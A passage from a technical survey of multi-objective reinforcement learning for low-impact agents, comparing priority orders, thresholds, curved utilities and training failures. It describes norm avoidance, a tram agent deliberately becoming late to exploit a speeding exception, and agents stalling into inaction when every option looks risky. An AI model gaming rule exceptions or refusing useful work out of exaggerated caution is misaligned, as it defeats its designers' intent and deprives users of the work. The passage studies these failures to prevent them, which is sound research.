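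Tercan and Prabhu also complain that slacks chosen to satisfy the guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want. They cite Pineda and colleagues, who found that an agent with looser slack can still be useful in practice, though it loses the guarantee. Qiu and colleagues avoid the accumulation by defining slack over complete policies. Their agent keeps every policy whose overall performance on objective i is within εᵢ of the best, then moves to objective i + 1. They add that computing these sets of policies directly is generally intractable, and their method uses approximations.

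Wray and colleagues also let the order of objectives depend on the state. Their example is a car that can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, the route planner puts self-driving roads first with no slack. If the driver is alert, it puts travel time first, with some slack so that the route can include more self-driving stretches. A low-impact robot could likewise put impact first in a room full of glassware and the task first, with slack, in a corridor. Regions with different orderings can conflict, because values in one region depend on what the agent will do in the next. The proof that their planning algorithm converges assumes that the region with the largest error converges first and then stays fixed.

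A designer can also allow slack on the harm objective. Alcaraz uses a small example with three actions, scored here as reward and expected violations: (10, 0), (20, −1) and (15, −0.2). If the agent strictly minimizes violations first, it picks the first action. With a tolerance of 0.3 on violations, the third action becomes acceptable, and the agent picks it for its higher reward. Alcaraz also suggests setting the tolerance as a share of the range between the best and worst actions. At 10% of the range, the limit is −0.1, which rules out the third action, so the agent picks the first again.

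An impact-first agent with slack of 0.3 and TLO-A with a threshold of −0.3 allow the same options whenever some option has no impact. If the least damaging option scores −0.5, TLO-A allows only that option, while the slack allows anything down to −0.8. Slack permits damage beyond what is unavoidable, which is useful if the job can't be done without damage and risky if the unavoidable damage is already serious.

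### Curved utilities

Smith and colleagues drop the order and apply a curve to each objective before adding the results. Their main proposal is SFELLA, short for split-function exp-log loss aversion:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) for x > 0
f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) for x ≤ 0

Each additional unit of gain counts for less than the one before, while each additional unit of loss counts for more. An impact of −1 becomes −1.7 and an impact of −3 becomes −19.1. The same curve applies to every objective, so the most negative one gets the most weight, and the designer doesn't have to specify in advance which one that will be.

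SFELLA belongs to a family. ELA uses 1 − exp(−x) everywhere, and LELA adds a linear term, giving −exp(−x) + x + 1. SEBA, for squared error based alignment, does distinguish between the objectives. It leaves the task return as it is and turns the impact x, which must be zero or negative, into −x². Applied to the totals for the three routes in Doors, the curves give these scores:

| Curve | Doors left open | Doors closed | Corridor |
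|---|---|---|---|
| SFELLA | 2.11 | 3.78 | 3.74 |
| ELA | −0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LELA | 43.28 | 44.00 | 42.00 |
| SEBA | 44 | 43 | 41 |

SFELLA closes the doors. On the flat part of the logarithm, the two extra steps lower utility by only 0.04, while an open door lowers it by 1.72. ELA also rejects the open-door route, but it flattens out so early that the closed-door route and the corridor differ by about 10⁻¹⁸. That is too little for standard computer arithmetic to represent next to 1, so the agent would have to choose between them at random. SEBA leaves the doors open, because the square of −1 is 1 and closing the doors lowers utility by 2. If the designer counted an open door as −2, the penalty would be 4 and SEBA would close them.

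Smith and colleagues give several reasons for preferring a curve to a threshold. A designer may not be able to name a suitable threshold in advance. Gradually reducing an objective's priority may also fit people's aims better than giving it full priority up to a point and none beyond it. It may also be closer to how people weigh values, given the evidence that they are averse to risk. Smith and colleagues add that a strict order could become inflexible with dozens of objectives.

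Doors and its variants give the strongest support to the argument about gradual priority. When the doors are jammed, SFELLA does not stand still, because 100 idle steps would score about −2.7 × 10⁴³ on the task, while going through scores 2.11. A designer who avoids a threshold still has to choose the units for each objective. If an open door counted as −0.01, SFELLA would subtract only 0.01 for it and leave the doors open. Smith and colleagues include a scaling factor for each objective in their formulas. They set it to 1 in their experiments and suggest that a person or a learning method could choose it.

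Unlike a weighted sum, SFELLA also depends on where zero lies. Removing the reward of 50 for reaching the goal makes no difference to a single-penalty agent, but it changes the task returns to −5, −7 and −9, which are on the steep part of SFELLA's curve. The open-door route then scores −149 and the closed-door route −1,096, so SFELLA leaves the doors open. Smith and colleagues intend zero to stand for taking no action, so that the sign of a score shows whether acting is better than not acting. A designer who uses SFELLA has to set the rewards so that zero has this meaning. SEBA is linear in the task reward, so it needs a natural zero only for impact.

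The result also depends on where the agent applies the curve. Smith and colleagues note that it can be applied to each reward as it arrives or to the Q-values when the agent chooses an action, and they chose the Q-values in their first experiment. In Doors, transforming each reward would give −1.72 for every step and −1.72 for opening a door, but only +0.69 for closing it, so closing a door would no longer cancel the penalty for opening it. Leaving the doors open would then score −6.4 and closing them no better than −9.1, so the agent would leave them open.

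### Target ranges without maximising

Every rule so far ends with the agent maximising something. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the agent a region of acceptable outcomes instead. They worry that an agent that maximises a slightly wrong objective will take extreme actions, and that the quantities people care about are often not things they want more of. The agent tracks several such quantities. Its instruction, called an aspiration, is a bounded convex set E of vectors, and a policy π fulfils it when the expected totals from the start state lie inside:

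V_π(s₀) ∈ E

Their example is a shopping trip to buy ten oranges or apples, in any mix, for at most €1 each. The acceptable outcomes are all combinations of o oranges, a apples and cost c with o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10. Oranges and apples count equally, and buying eleven pieces of fruit is as wrong as buying nine.

The agent updates its aspiration after every step. If it buys four oranges for €3, the aspiration for the rest of the trip becomes six more pieces of fruit for at most €7. Before each choice, the agent looks for actions and accompanying targets that keep the overall average inside the set. If an action's result is random, the agent gives each possible next state its own target, and those targets must also average out correctly. The agent never accepts a target it cannot reach from its current state, so an aspiration that was achievable at the start stays achievable.

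Finding the exact set of achievable expected totals would take a lot of computation, so Dima and colleagues approximate it with a smaller set inside it, defined by d + 1 reference policies for d quantities. For two quantities, three policies mark the corners of a triangle, and the agent can reach any expected totals inside it by mixing them. The computation needed for preparation grows linearly with the number of possible transitions. The method needs a model of the environment and works only where no state can recur, so Doors, in which the agent can walk back and forth, would need a clock as part of its state.

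Many policies usually fulfil the same aspiration, so Dima and colleagues choose among the acceptable actions using heuristic safety criteria. In Doors, an aspiration of 42 to 44 on the task and exactly 0 on impact leads to the closed-door route. Neither objective has priority over the other, and the shape of the aspiration set determines any trade-off between them.

The guarantee covers only expected totals, which is a serious limitation for low-impact agents. Suppose the designer accepts a task return of at least 44 and an impact of at least −0.5. An agent that chooses between the open-door and closed-door routes by coin toss averages (44, −0.5) and fulfils the aspiration, but it leaves the doors open in half its runs. Widening a range to make a task feasible can therefore permit full damage in some runs. If any open door is unacceptable, the designer has to set the impact range to 0.

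### Ranking violations above non-compliance above reward

An order can have more than two levels, and Alcaraz uses such an order to deal with what the paper calls norm avoidance. Norms often have exceptions, and an agent can bring one about on purpose. For instance, a tram may be allowed to exceed the speed limit only if it is running late. It can linger at a stop to collect more passengers, become late and then speed up, earning more without breaking the rule as written.

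To detect it, the agent keeps separate estimates for violations and for non-compliance. A violation is a breach of a norm that is in force. Non-compliance also covers doing what the norm forbids while an exception applies. The agent is responsible for the exception if it took an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. It then ranks actions in this order:

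violations ≻ non-compliance with norms whose exceptions the agent caused ≻ reward

For the tram, speeding while on schedule fails at the first level. Lingering and then speeding passes the first level but fails at the second. Leaving on time passes both, so the tram leaves on time even though it collects less reward.

Under this order, a car may drive on the pavement when an obstacle it did not cause blocks the road, and it would do so even if a longer, fully lawful road were open. Alcaraz's extended version adds two levels before reward, first reaching the goal and then compliance in general. The car now takes the detour if there is one. Otherwise it uses the pavement, because reaching the goal ranks above complying with a norm that someone else's obstacle has suspended. Swapping those two levels would leave a car with no detour stuck at the obstacle, for the same reason that a strict impact-first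 agent stays at the start when the doors jam.

### The rules side by side

The table assumes the original Doors layout, with the impact of an open door counted as −1.

| Rule | Number the designer supplies | Route in Doors | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order, task first | None | Doors left open | Choosing between equally good ways to do a job |
| Strict order, impact first | None | Doors closed | Jobs that have a way of causing no damage |
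| TLO-A | Impact threshold | Doors closed if the threshold is above −1 | Jobs where a small risk of damage is acceptable |
| Threshold on the task, task first | Task return that is good enough | Doors closed if the threshold is above 41 and at most 43 | Jobs with a known standard, such as a deadline |
| Thresholds on both, impact first | One threshold for each objective | Doors closed if the impact threshold is above −1 | Minimum standards for both the work and the damage |
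| Task first with slack | Acceptable loss of task return | Doors closed if the slack is at least 2, with the task breaking ties | Jobs whose best possible return varies from place to place |
| SFELLA | Units and zero point of each objective | Doors closed | Several objectives with no fixed order |
| SEBA | Units of impact relative to the task | Doors left open | Soft limits with a natural zero, such as no harm |
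| Aspiration set | Acceptable range for each quantity | Doors closed for a task return of 42 to 44 and an impact of 0 | Jobs with target amounts |
| Violations, then self-caused non-compliance, then reward | None, but the norms and their exceptions must be written out | Not applicable | Rules with exceptions that an agent could exploit |

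## Training the agent, from tables to neural networks

An ordering rule compares routes by their returns, which a learning agent has to estimate while it acts. In a small gridworld, the agent can store its estimates in a table. If there are too many states to list, or if actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the agent needs a neural network.

### Multi-objective Q(λ), line by line

The low-impact agents in the gridworlds learn by multi-objective Q(λ), a form of Q-learning that uses vectors of Q-values. Vamplew and colleagues give a general version in their 2024 paper on value-based methods. A revision of that paper corrects how earlier descriptions handled discounting, including the one in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025).

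At the start of a run, the agent sets its accumulated reward **P** to zero on every objective. It then repeats these steps, where t counts the actions taken so far:

1. It takes action a in state s and observes the next state s′ and a reward vector **R**. In Doors, opening the first door gives (−1, −1).
2. It adds the reward to the total: **P** ← **P** + γᵗ**R**.
3. For each action a′ available in s′, it estimates the return of the whole run: **V**(a′) = **P** + γᵗ⁺¹**Q**(s′, a′).
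4. It applies the ordering rule to these vectors to find the greedy action a*, the best one by its current estimates. An exploration rule picks the action it will actually take, which may be a different one.
5. It computes the error in its old estimate, **δ** = **R** + γ**Q**(s′, a*) − **Q**(s, a), and adds α**δ** to **Q**(s, a).
6. It adds a smaller share of the same error to its estimates for earlier steps of the run.

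The Doors environment illustrates why the agent adds past rewards to its estimates of future ones. Suppose the agent has opened the first door and moved one cell, so its past rewards **P** are (−2, −1). Its future return is (47, 0) if it leaves the doors open and (45, +1) if it closes them. Adding **P** gives totals of (45, −1) and (43, 0), and TLO-A with an impact threshold of −0.5 closes the doors because only the second total passes. Without **P**, both futures pass the threshold, and the agent leaves the doors open because 47 is more than 45.

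When the agent updates its estimates, it uses the same greedy next action a* for every objective. If each objective used its own best next action, the task estimate would describe a run that leaves the doors open and the impact estimate a run that closes them. The combined estimate would be (45, 0), which no route in Doors can achieve.

The λ in the algorithm's name sets how far back each correction reaches. An estimate from k steps earlier receives (γλ)ᵏ of the correction. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the 50-point reward for reaching the goal changes the estimate for the first of eight actions at 70% of full strength (0.95⁷). Without this mechanism, the goal reward would spread back only one step per run. The agent does not pass corrections back past an exploratory action, because the rewards after it no longer reflect what its greedy policy would have earned.

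### Why the state includes past rewards and time

Since the best action can depend on **P**, the agent needs separate estimates for different values of **P**. Suppose an agent in Doors puts the task first with a threshold of 42, and is one move from the goal with only the last door open behind it. Finishing at once gives a future return of (50, 0), and closing the door first gives (49, +1). If the agent has wasted no steps, **P** is (−6, −1), and closing the door gives a total of (43, 0), which meets the threshold. If it has wasted two steps, closing the door gives a total of only (41, 0), so the agent finishes at once with (42, −1). The cell and the doors are the same in both cases, so a single table entry for both would mix up the estimates that lead to these two choices.

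Besides **P**, Vamplew and colleagues add the elapsed time to the augmented state, in the form γᵗ. They know of no earlier work on multi-objective Q-learning that identified the need for elapsed time outside problems with a fixed length. Time matters because the agent discounts its future estimates by γᵗ before adding **P**. Suppose γ is 0.9, the impact threshold is −1.5, and an agent with an accumulated impact of −1 considers an action with an estimated future impact of −1. After 2 steps, the total would be −1.81, which is below the threshold. After 10 steps, it would be −1.35, which meets the threshold. Using γᵗ instead of t keeps the added value between 0 and 1 however long the run lasts. In the gridworlds, γ is 1, so γᵗ is constant and the agent can ignore it.

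The drawback is a larger table. With an undiscounted potential-based impact reward, the table can leave out the impact part of **P**, but it still needs the task part, as the wasted steps in Doors show.

### Exploration by ranking

An agent that always took the greedy action would never discover that closing a door is possible. Softmax exploration, a standard remedy, gives higher-valued actions a higher probability, but it needs a single number for each action, and TLO-A produces a ranking instead. Softmax-t therefore counts how many other available actions each action beats under the ordering rule. An action that beats n others gets a probability proportional to exp(n/T), where T is a temperature that falls during training.

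With four actions that beat 3, 2, 1 and 0 others, a temperature of 10 gives probabilities of 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%, which is close to random choice. At a temperature of 1, the best action has a probability of 64%. Changing the units of an objective doesn't affect exploration as long as the ranking stays the same. But a ranking ignores how bad an action is, so the agent tries a disastrous second-best action as often as a harmless one.

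The published settings for the gridworlds are a learning rate α of 0.1, λ of 0.95 and a temperature that falls exponentially from 10 to 0.01. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, then ran 100 more with the finished policy. The experimenters repeated each condition 100 times. The temperature falls below 1 after about 1,670 episodes, and halfway through training the agent chooses the best of four actions with a probability of 96%. These experiments measured side effects directly, through true performance.

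### Lexicographic Q-learning

Skalse, Hammond, Griffin and Abate developed algorithms for strict priority orders in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their lexicographic Q-learning agent keeps a separate Q-value for each reward. To choose an action, it narrows the available actions one reward at a time, like the slack rule of Wray and colleagues, with a small tolerance τ as the slack in each choice. The agent picks at random from the actions left at the end. With a small probability, it picks from all the actions instead, in order to explore. After each step, it updates every Q-value:

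Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γᵢ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′) ]

Here the maximum covers only the actions in s′ that are near-best on every higher-priority reward. No reward ranks above the first, so its estimates are ordinary Q-values. The estimates for the second reward are for an agent that never gives up more than τ of the first in any one choice. The state doesn't need to include past rewards, because they add the same amount to every action's total and so leave a strict order unchanged. With τ = 0, the method is the 1998 algorithm of Gábor and colleagues.

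The tolerance has to be large enough to cover errors in the estimates. It also has to be smaller than any real difference, or the agent will treat a worse action as a tie. Skalse, Hammond and their co-authors prove that the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- All rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy reaches the end of a run with probability one.
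- The learning rates for each action in each state add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum. The agent must therefore try every action in every state infinitely often.
- The tolerance is above zero and smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of two actions. Exact ties can't count as gaps here, since they would leave no room for any tolerance.

The usual gridworld set-up breaks two of these conditions. In Doors, γ is 1, and an agent that keeps walking into a wall never finishes. Discounting would fix this, but lasting damage would then count for less in longer runs. A constant learning rate of 0.1 breaks the fourth condition because the sum of its squares grows without limit. The last condition is hard to check because the designer rarely knows the true gaps before training.

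Skalse and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for any positive tolerance. If the first four conditions hold, the eventual loss on each of the first two rewards is at most τ/(1 − γ), the same bound as for slack applied to single actions. The bound does not extend to a third reward, because a looser tolerance on the first reward can admit an action that scores well on the second and may have any value on the third.

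The designer can also set the tolerance as a share of the best available value, which helps when the scale of the rewards is unknown. This doesn't suit an impact objective, because its best value is often 0. The tolerance would then also be 0, in the cases where ties matter most.

### Policy gradients with a priority order

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The policy has parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and the gradient of the expected return shows which small change in θ would improve it fastest. For a priority order, Skalse and colleagues maximise each objective Kᵢ in turn while protecting the objectives above it:

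maximise Kᵢ(θ), subject to Kⱼ(θ) ≥ kⱼ − τ for every j < i

The level kⱼ is what the agent has already achieved on objective j, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance how safe the agent can be. Each protected objective has a multiplier that rises when performance drops below kⱼ − τ and otherwise falls towards zero. The agent then updates its policy using a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients. In effect, the multipliers bring back the penalty weight, but training sets and keeps adjusting them. The agent trains on all the objectives at once, with slower learning rates for those lower in the order, so that the higher ones have nearly settled while the lower ones are still changing.

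Skalse, Hammond and their co-authors built two such agents from standard policy-gradient methods, LA2C from A2C and LPPO from PPO. They also built LDQN, a version of lexicographic Q-learning with a neural network. They compared all three agents with RCPO, AproPO and VaR_AC, which maximise reward within a preset limit on cost. The lexicographic agents had no preset limit and minimised cost first, then maximised reward. Each agent had ten runs in each of three environments.

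| Environment | Source of cost | Cost limit for RCPO | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe: balance a pole on a moving cart | Cart leaves a safe region | 10 | All but VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies, and LDQN earned the most reward among these |
| GridNav: reach a goal on a large grid, with a 10% chance of a random move at each step | Agent enters an unsafe square | 5 | LDQN was the safest but earned no reward; LA2C and LPPO earned the most, with safety similar to RCPO and VaR_AC |
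| Intersection: drive through dense traffic | Each collision | 1 | Every agent had about the same cost as a random one; LA2C and RCPO earned the most reward among the constrained agents |

Skalse, Hammond and their co-authors say their agents "fail gracefully" in Intersection because they still improve on the second objective when the first is too hard. In a low-impact agent, this would be a fault. The cars learned to reach their destination more often while colliding about as often as a random driver, but a car that can't learn to avoid collisions should stop. The algorithms also guarantee safety only for the final policy, not during learning.

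Another CartSafe test varied LDQN's tolerance from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Performance changed gradually, which suggests that a slightly wrong tolerance would not sharply reduce performance there. In a separate test on randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards. None of the experiments measured side effects. The designer specified every cost in advance, so the experiments tested the priority order but not a general measure of disturbance.

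### Projected gradients and continuous actions

Lexicographic Q-learning has to list the available actions and filter them, which is impossible if an action can be any steering angle. Policy gradient methods don't need a list of actions. Projection methods also avoid multipliers by changing the direction of each update.

Suppose the gradient for impact is (1, 0) and the gradient for the task is (−1, 1). Following the task gradient would make impact worse, because its first entry has the opposite sign. Projection removes that part and leaves (0, 1), which improves the task and, to a first approximation, leaves impact unchanged.

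The approximation fails when the objective curves. For example, a policy might have two parameters, x and y, and a high-priority objective of −x² − y² with a threshold of −1. At (1, 0), the objective is at the threshold. A step of length 0.1 at right angles to the gradient leads to (1, 0.1), where the objective is −1.01, below the threshold. If the agent tilts the step 3° towards the gradient, the objective is about −0.9995, which meets the threshold.

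Tercan and Prabhu build this tilt into their method by projecting each lower-priority gradient onto a cone around every higher-priority gradient, which keeps the angle between them to at most 90° − Δ. The designer chooses Δ, and a larger value protects the higher objective more. At each update, the agent finds the first objective that is still below its threshold, takes its gradient and projects it onto the cones for all the objectives above it. If no direction lies within all the cones, the agent makes no update. An optional rule ignores any higher objective that is comfortably above its threshold, so that the agent can give up some of the surplus.

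They prove that small enough steps never lower the protected objectives if every objective is concave and smooth. Neural network policies don't generally meet that condition, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. Tercan and Prabhu combined the projection with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes an action more likely the higher the return that followed it. They tested it in mazes with penalty tiles worth −4 or −5:

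- With avoiding the tiles first and speed second, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of 100 test episodes.
- With reaching the goal first and avoiding the tiles second, 4 of 10 did so after 4,000 training episodes.

They had shown that thresholded Q-learning fails in this second kind of maze, so four successes are an improvement, but a designer couldn't rely on a single training run. In a third test, the agent had to find one fruit among the leaves of a five-level tree, with six nutrients as the objectives. Thresholded Q-learning and projection with Δ = 0 both failed, but projection with a suitable Δ found the fruit. All three tests used a small set of discrete actions, and none measured side effects. The designer had marked the penalty tiles on the map.

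Qiu and colleagues tested their method, LPPG-RL, on continuous movement. It uses projection without a tilt, finding the update direction d closest to the gradient of the objective being trained, subject to gᵢ · d ≥ 0 for every higher-priority gradient gᵢ. One subtraction gives this direction when there are two objectives, but with more, a projection for one objective can undo an earlier projection for another. LPPG-RL therefore uses Dykstra's algorithm, which stores what each projection removed and accounts for it in the next round. The algorithm converges to the closest direction that satisfies all the constraints.

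In a navigation task with one goal, this took 0.93 milliseconds, against 18.3 for the fastest general-purpose solver. With 50 goals, the times were nearly equal, at 686 and 702 milliseconds, and with 100 goals the general-purpose solver was slightly faster. A low-impact agent with two or three objectives would be close to the one-goal case.

Projection protects the higher objectives but doesn't necessarily improve them. If the agent always trains the lowest objective, it may stop making progress on those above. LPPG-RL therefore picks an objective at random for each update, trains it and protects those above it. If no useful update direction exists, it moves up to the next objective. Qiu and colleagues call this "subproblem exploration".

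Qiu and colleagues tested LPPG-RL on a 10 × 10 map where the agent chose how far to move in each direction. Its objectives, in order of priority, were to stay on the map, avoid a rectangular obstacle and reach a goal behind it. They compared it with LPPO, Tercan and Prabhu's method, and LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration, training each ten times for a million steps. The three alternatives earned more for reaching the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle, while full LPPG-RL completed all three objectives. It scored 98 out of 100 for staying on the map, a shortfall they attribute to leftover exploration noise.

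With a second goal added, swapping the two goals' priorities also swapped the agent's preference. These results come from one simple environment designed by the developers of LPPG-RL, and the alternative methods depend on settings, such as thresholds, that Qiu and colleagues found hard to choose. The agent incurred safety costs for leaving the map and entering the obstacle. Nothing in the environment could be moved or broken, so the tests didn't measure side effects.

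### Priority orders for language models

Language models also have objectives that shouldn't trade off freely. For example, a short answer is useful only if it is correct. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026), Jang, Campos and Qi train a model to respect such priorities by having it learn from several specialist models. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). The student then adjusts its probabilities towards the teacher's.

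The LMOPD method starts with specialist models already trained to be good at particular objectives. It checks each student response against the objectives in order and sends it to the specialist for the first objective the response fails. A wrong answer goes to the correctness specialist, however long the response is. A correct, well-reasoned answer goes to the conciseness specialist if it scores below average for conciseness among the student's responses to the same prompt. A response that passes every check leaves the student essentially unchanged.

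The conciseness specialist may still conflict with the correctness specialist on a token. For each specialist, LMOPD takes the difference between the specialist's log-probabilities and the student's, and removes any part that points against a higher-priority specialist's difference. The arithmetic is the same as in gradient projection, but it applies to the model's output probabilities, which takes much less computation than a separate gradient for each specialist.

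The student was a model with about 30 billion parameters from the AI company Cohere. Jang, Campos and Qi tested it on three sets of competition mathematics problems, with 50 responses per problem. They report retained gain, where 0% is the original model's score and 100% is the best specialist's. In the larger experiment, four specialists covered five objectives, listed here from highest to lowest priority.

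| Method | Correct answer | Correct reasoning | Checking the work | Efficient reasoning | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMOPD | 90.6% | 88.6% | −6.8% | −2.4% | 28.0% |
| LMOPD without projection | 54.0% | 69.5% | −18.4% | 4.3% | 39.7% |
| Random choice of specialist | −53.7% | −2.0% | −39.6% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| Other rewards count only if the answer is correct | 57.1% | 55.7% | 3.2% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
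| Weighted sum, equal weights | −373.4% | −265.0% | −161.5% | 95.1% | 182.1% |
| Weighted sum, correctness weighted 25 times | −25.7% | 5.6% | −35.6% | 36.0% | 46.3% |

The weighted sums show that the problem with penalty weights also occurs in a model much larger than a gridworld agent. With equal weights, the average response shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. A weight of 25 on correctness raised accuracy to 70.0%, still below the original model's.

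LMOPD kept most of the gains on the two highest priorities but fell slightly below the original model on the next two. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that strict routing can leave later specialists with too few responses to correct. The percentages of retained gains also make small differences look large, because the best specialist answered 75.2% of the problems correctly, only four percentage points above the original model. Projection's increase from 54.0% to 90.6% is therefore about 1.5 points of accuracy. The standard errors on the retained gains are 13 to 15 percentage points, and they reflect the sampling of test responses, not differences between training runs. The experiment with four specialists had only one training run for each method.

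In a smaller experiment with two specialists, the objectives were, in order of priority, correctness, reasoning quality and conciseness. LMOPD matched the best specialist on the first two and kept 46.9% of the conciseness gain. Projection was rarely needed, because only 0.6% of the responses involved a higher-priority specialist that could conflict. Three training runs gave average retained gains of 81.2%, 84.4% and 95.1%.

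LMOPD's tests measured the quality of mathematical answers, but not side effects or any other safety objective. To make low impact the top priority, a developer would need a way to score how much disturbance each response causes and a specialist that already avoids it. For a model that edits files or sends messages, the score would have to cover the effects of those actions as well as the text.

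## How training goes wrong and how to notice

An agent with a threshold chooses actions using estimates of its returns, so a small error in one estimate can change its behaviour completely. Researchers have studied these failures mostly in toy problems, where they can work out the right policy by hand and count how often training finds it.

### Estimates that drift across the threshold

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* was the first work to report that noisy Q-values cause problems for action-selection rules such as TLO-A. For example, in the version of BreakableBottles in which only pairs of bottles count, carrying two bottles has an expected impact of −0.27, and waiting at the supply end has an impact of 0. With a threshold of −0.3 and accurate estimates, both options pass, and the agent sets off because delivery earns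 more. If its estimate for setting off is −0.31, an error of 0.04, only waiting passes, so the agent stays where it is and delivers nothing.

Errors of this size are easy to produce. With the learning rate of 0.1 from the gridworld experiments, a running average moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, so one broken bottle takes an accurate estimate from −0.27 to −0.34. Two runs without a breakage would bring it back above the threshold of −0.3, but the agent now sets off only when it explores. At a learning rate of 0.01, five breakages in a row are needed to push the estimate below the threshold.

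A thresholded agent can settle on the wrong action if chance rewards during training push its estimate for the right one below the threshold. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021) saw this in a two-step problem in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*. The first step gives a reward of 1 or 3 on the first objective with equal probability, and the agent then chooses one of five actions. The threshold was 4.4, and the action they wanted the agent to choose had a true average of 4.5. The agent found it in 19 of 20 runs. In the other, the first-step reward averaged 1.89 during training instead of 2, so the right action seemed to average 4.39, and the agent settled on one that scored 5 instead of 6 on the second objective.

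Late in training, such an error can become permanent. In Space Traders, another problem from the same paper, a ship delivers goods to a planet and returns home. The agent has to minimise travel time while completing at least 88% of its missions, and one route home succeeds 90% of the time. In one run of 20,000 episodes, the agent favoured that route until about episode 13,500, when its estimate of the success rate fell below 88%. By then it rarely explored, so it didn't try the route often enough to correct the estimate, and it finished with the slowest policy available.

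Ding and colleagues detected the problem by recording, at every episode, the policy the agent would follow if it stopped exploring. In Space Traders, this policy kept changing and sometimes missed the threshold. Twenty runs with the same settings ended in four different policies. When Ding and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily to zero, the policy settled after about 15,000 episodes, and all twenty runs ended in the same policy. That policy was wrong, however, because Space Traders also has a problem that accurate estimates don't solve. Agreement between runs therefore rules out noise as the cause of a failure, but it doesn't show that the agent has learned the right policy.

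### Paralysis during learning

An agent with accurate estimates can also stall if exploration leads it into a state it can't leave safely. In the ordinary BreakableBottles, a TLO-A agent with a threshold of −0.1 should carry one bottle at a time. If it picks up a second bottle while exploring, it has no action for putting one back. Every way of finishing the task is then too risky, but waiting at the supply end has no impact, so the agent waits and loses a point per step until exploratory moves happen to carry it across.

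In experiments comparing TLO-A with SFELLA, TLO-A's task return in some BreakableBottles runs stopped improving at around episode 2,000 and caught up with SFELLA's only at around episode 4,000. The exploration schedule fits this timing. At episode 2,000, softmax-t still picks one of the two lower-ranked actions about one time in five, so the agent often takes a second bottle by accident and enters the state where it stalls. Earlier in training, its moves are random enough to get it out of that state. By episode 3,000, it picks a lower-ranked action about once in 550 choices, and by episode 4,000 practically never, so it no longer enters that state.

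A flat or falling task return together with long runs is the sign to look for. The problem doesn't show up in the impact score, because an agent that stands still gets a perfect score. Tests of the finished policy can also miss it, because that policy never picks up a second bottle. If a person handed the trained agent a second bottle, it might still stop and wait.

As with the jammed doors, SFELLA doesn't stall here, because it subtracts only 0.31 for an expected impact of −0.27. The drawback is that an agent already holding two bottles will accept the 27% risk of breaking one.

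Smith and colleagues describe another kind of paralysis, which could affect agents with many objectives. If an agent ranks each action by its worst score on any objective, and doing nothing scores 0, it will reject any action that scores negatively on even one objective. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of scoring negatively on each of 50 unrelated objectives. It then has a 92% chance of scoring negatively on at least one, so the agent will usually do nothing. Smith and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's choice with the one it would make by simply adding up its scores on all the objectives. If it would act under the simple sum, but its own rule vetoes the action and no other usable plan exists, it should ask a person for help. They proposed this as future work and did not test it.

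### Averages that hide the outcomes

A Q-value vector is an average over everything that may follow an action. Whether an average is enough depends on what the designer wants. Let U be a utility function, which turns a vector of returns into one score. A designer can apply it to uncertain returns in two ways:

expected scalarised return (ESR) = E[ U( Σₜ γᵗ **R**ₜ ) ]
scalarised expected return (SER) = U( E[ Σₜ γᵗ **R**ₜ ] )

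Under ESR, each run gets a score, and the agent maximises the average score. Under SER, the returns are first averaged over many runs, and the agent maximises the score of that average. ESR suits a patient choosing a treatment they will go through only once. SER suits a delivery company that cares about its average time and fuel use over many trips. TLO-A with a threshold of −0.3 lets the agent carry two bottles under SER, but under ESR every run in which a bottle breaks counts as a failure.

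Learned averages are the right input for SER, but they may not contain enough information for ESR. Vamplew and colleagues (2024) call the resulting errors value function interference. In their example, there are three objectives, the last two always negative, and

U = 2x₁ − x₂x₃

One action gives a reward of (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability. Either outcome has a utility of 14 − (1 × 5) = 9. The other action always gives (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 16 − (3 × 3) = 7. The first action is therefore better in every run. But its average reward is (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 14 − (3 × 3) = 5, so an agent that computes utility from average rewards picks the second action.

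Vamplew and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on this choice for 500 episodes, with 100 runs for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. At learning rates of 0.7 or less, all but one run ended with the wrong action. Only very high learning rates worked, because they keep the estimate close to the latest outcome and stop it from settling on the average. The agent chooses correctly only if the estimate is within about 15% of the gap between the two outcomes from one of them. Such high rates are unlikely to work in larger problems with random outcomes.

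Interference can occur even if nothing in the environment is random. Vamplew and colleagues turned the two outcomes of the better action into two later choices, each with a utility of 9. Q-learning usually breaks ties at random, so the estimate for the earlier step again drifted towards (7, −3, −3), and the agent often avoided that step. Always choosing the tied action with the lowest number led to the wrong policy in 1,493 fewer runs (almost 30% of the total) than random tie-breaking did. Always choosing the highest number led to it in 1,385 fewer. Only the first rule happened to favour the right opening move, so the improvement came mainly from removing the randomness.

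Even with fixed tie-breaking, some settings still failed in every run. Vamplew and colleagues suspected that the later action the agent rated best also kept changing. To test this, they lowered the first reward of one of the tied actions by 0.0001. Almost all runs then found the best policy, even with random tie-breaking.

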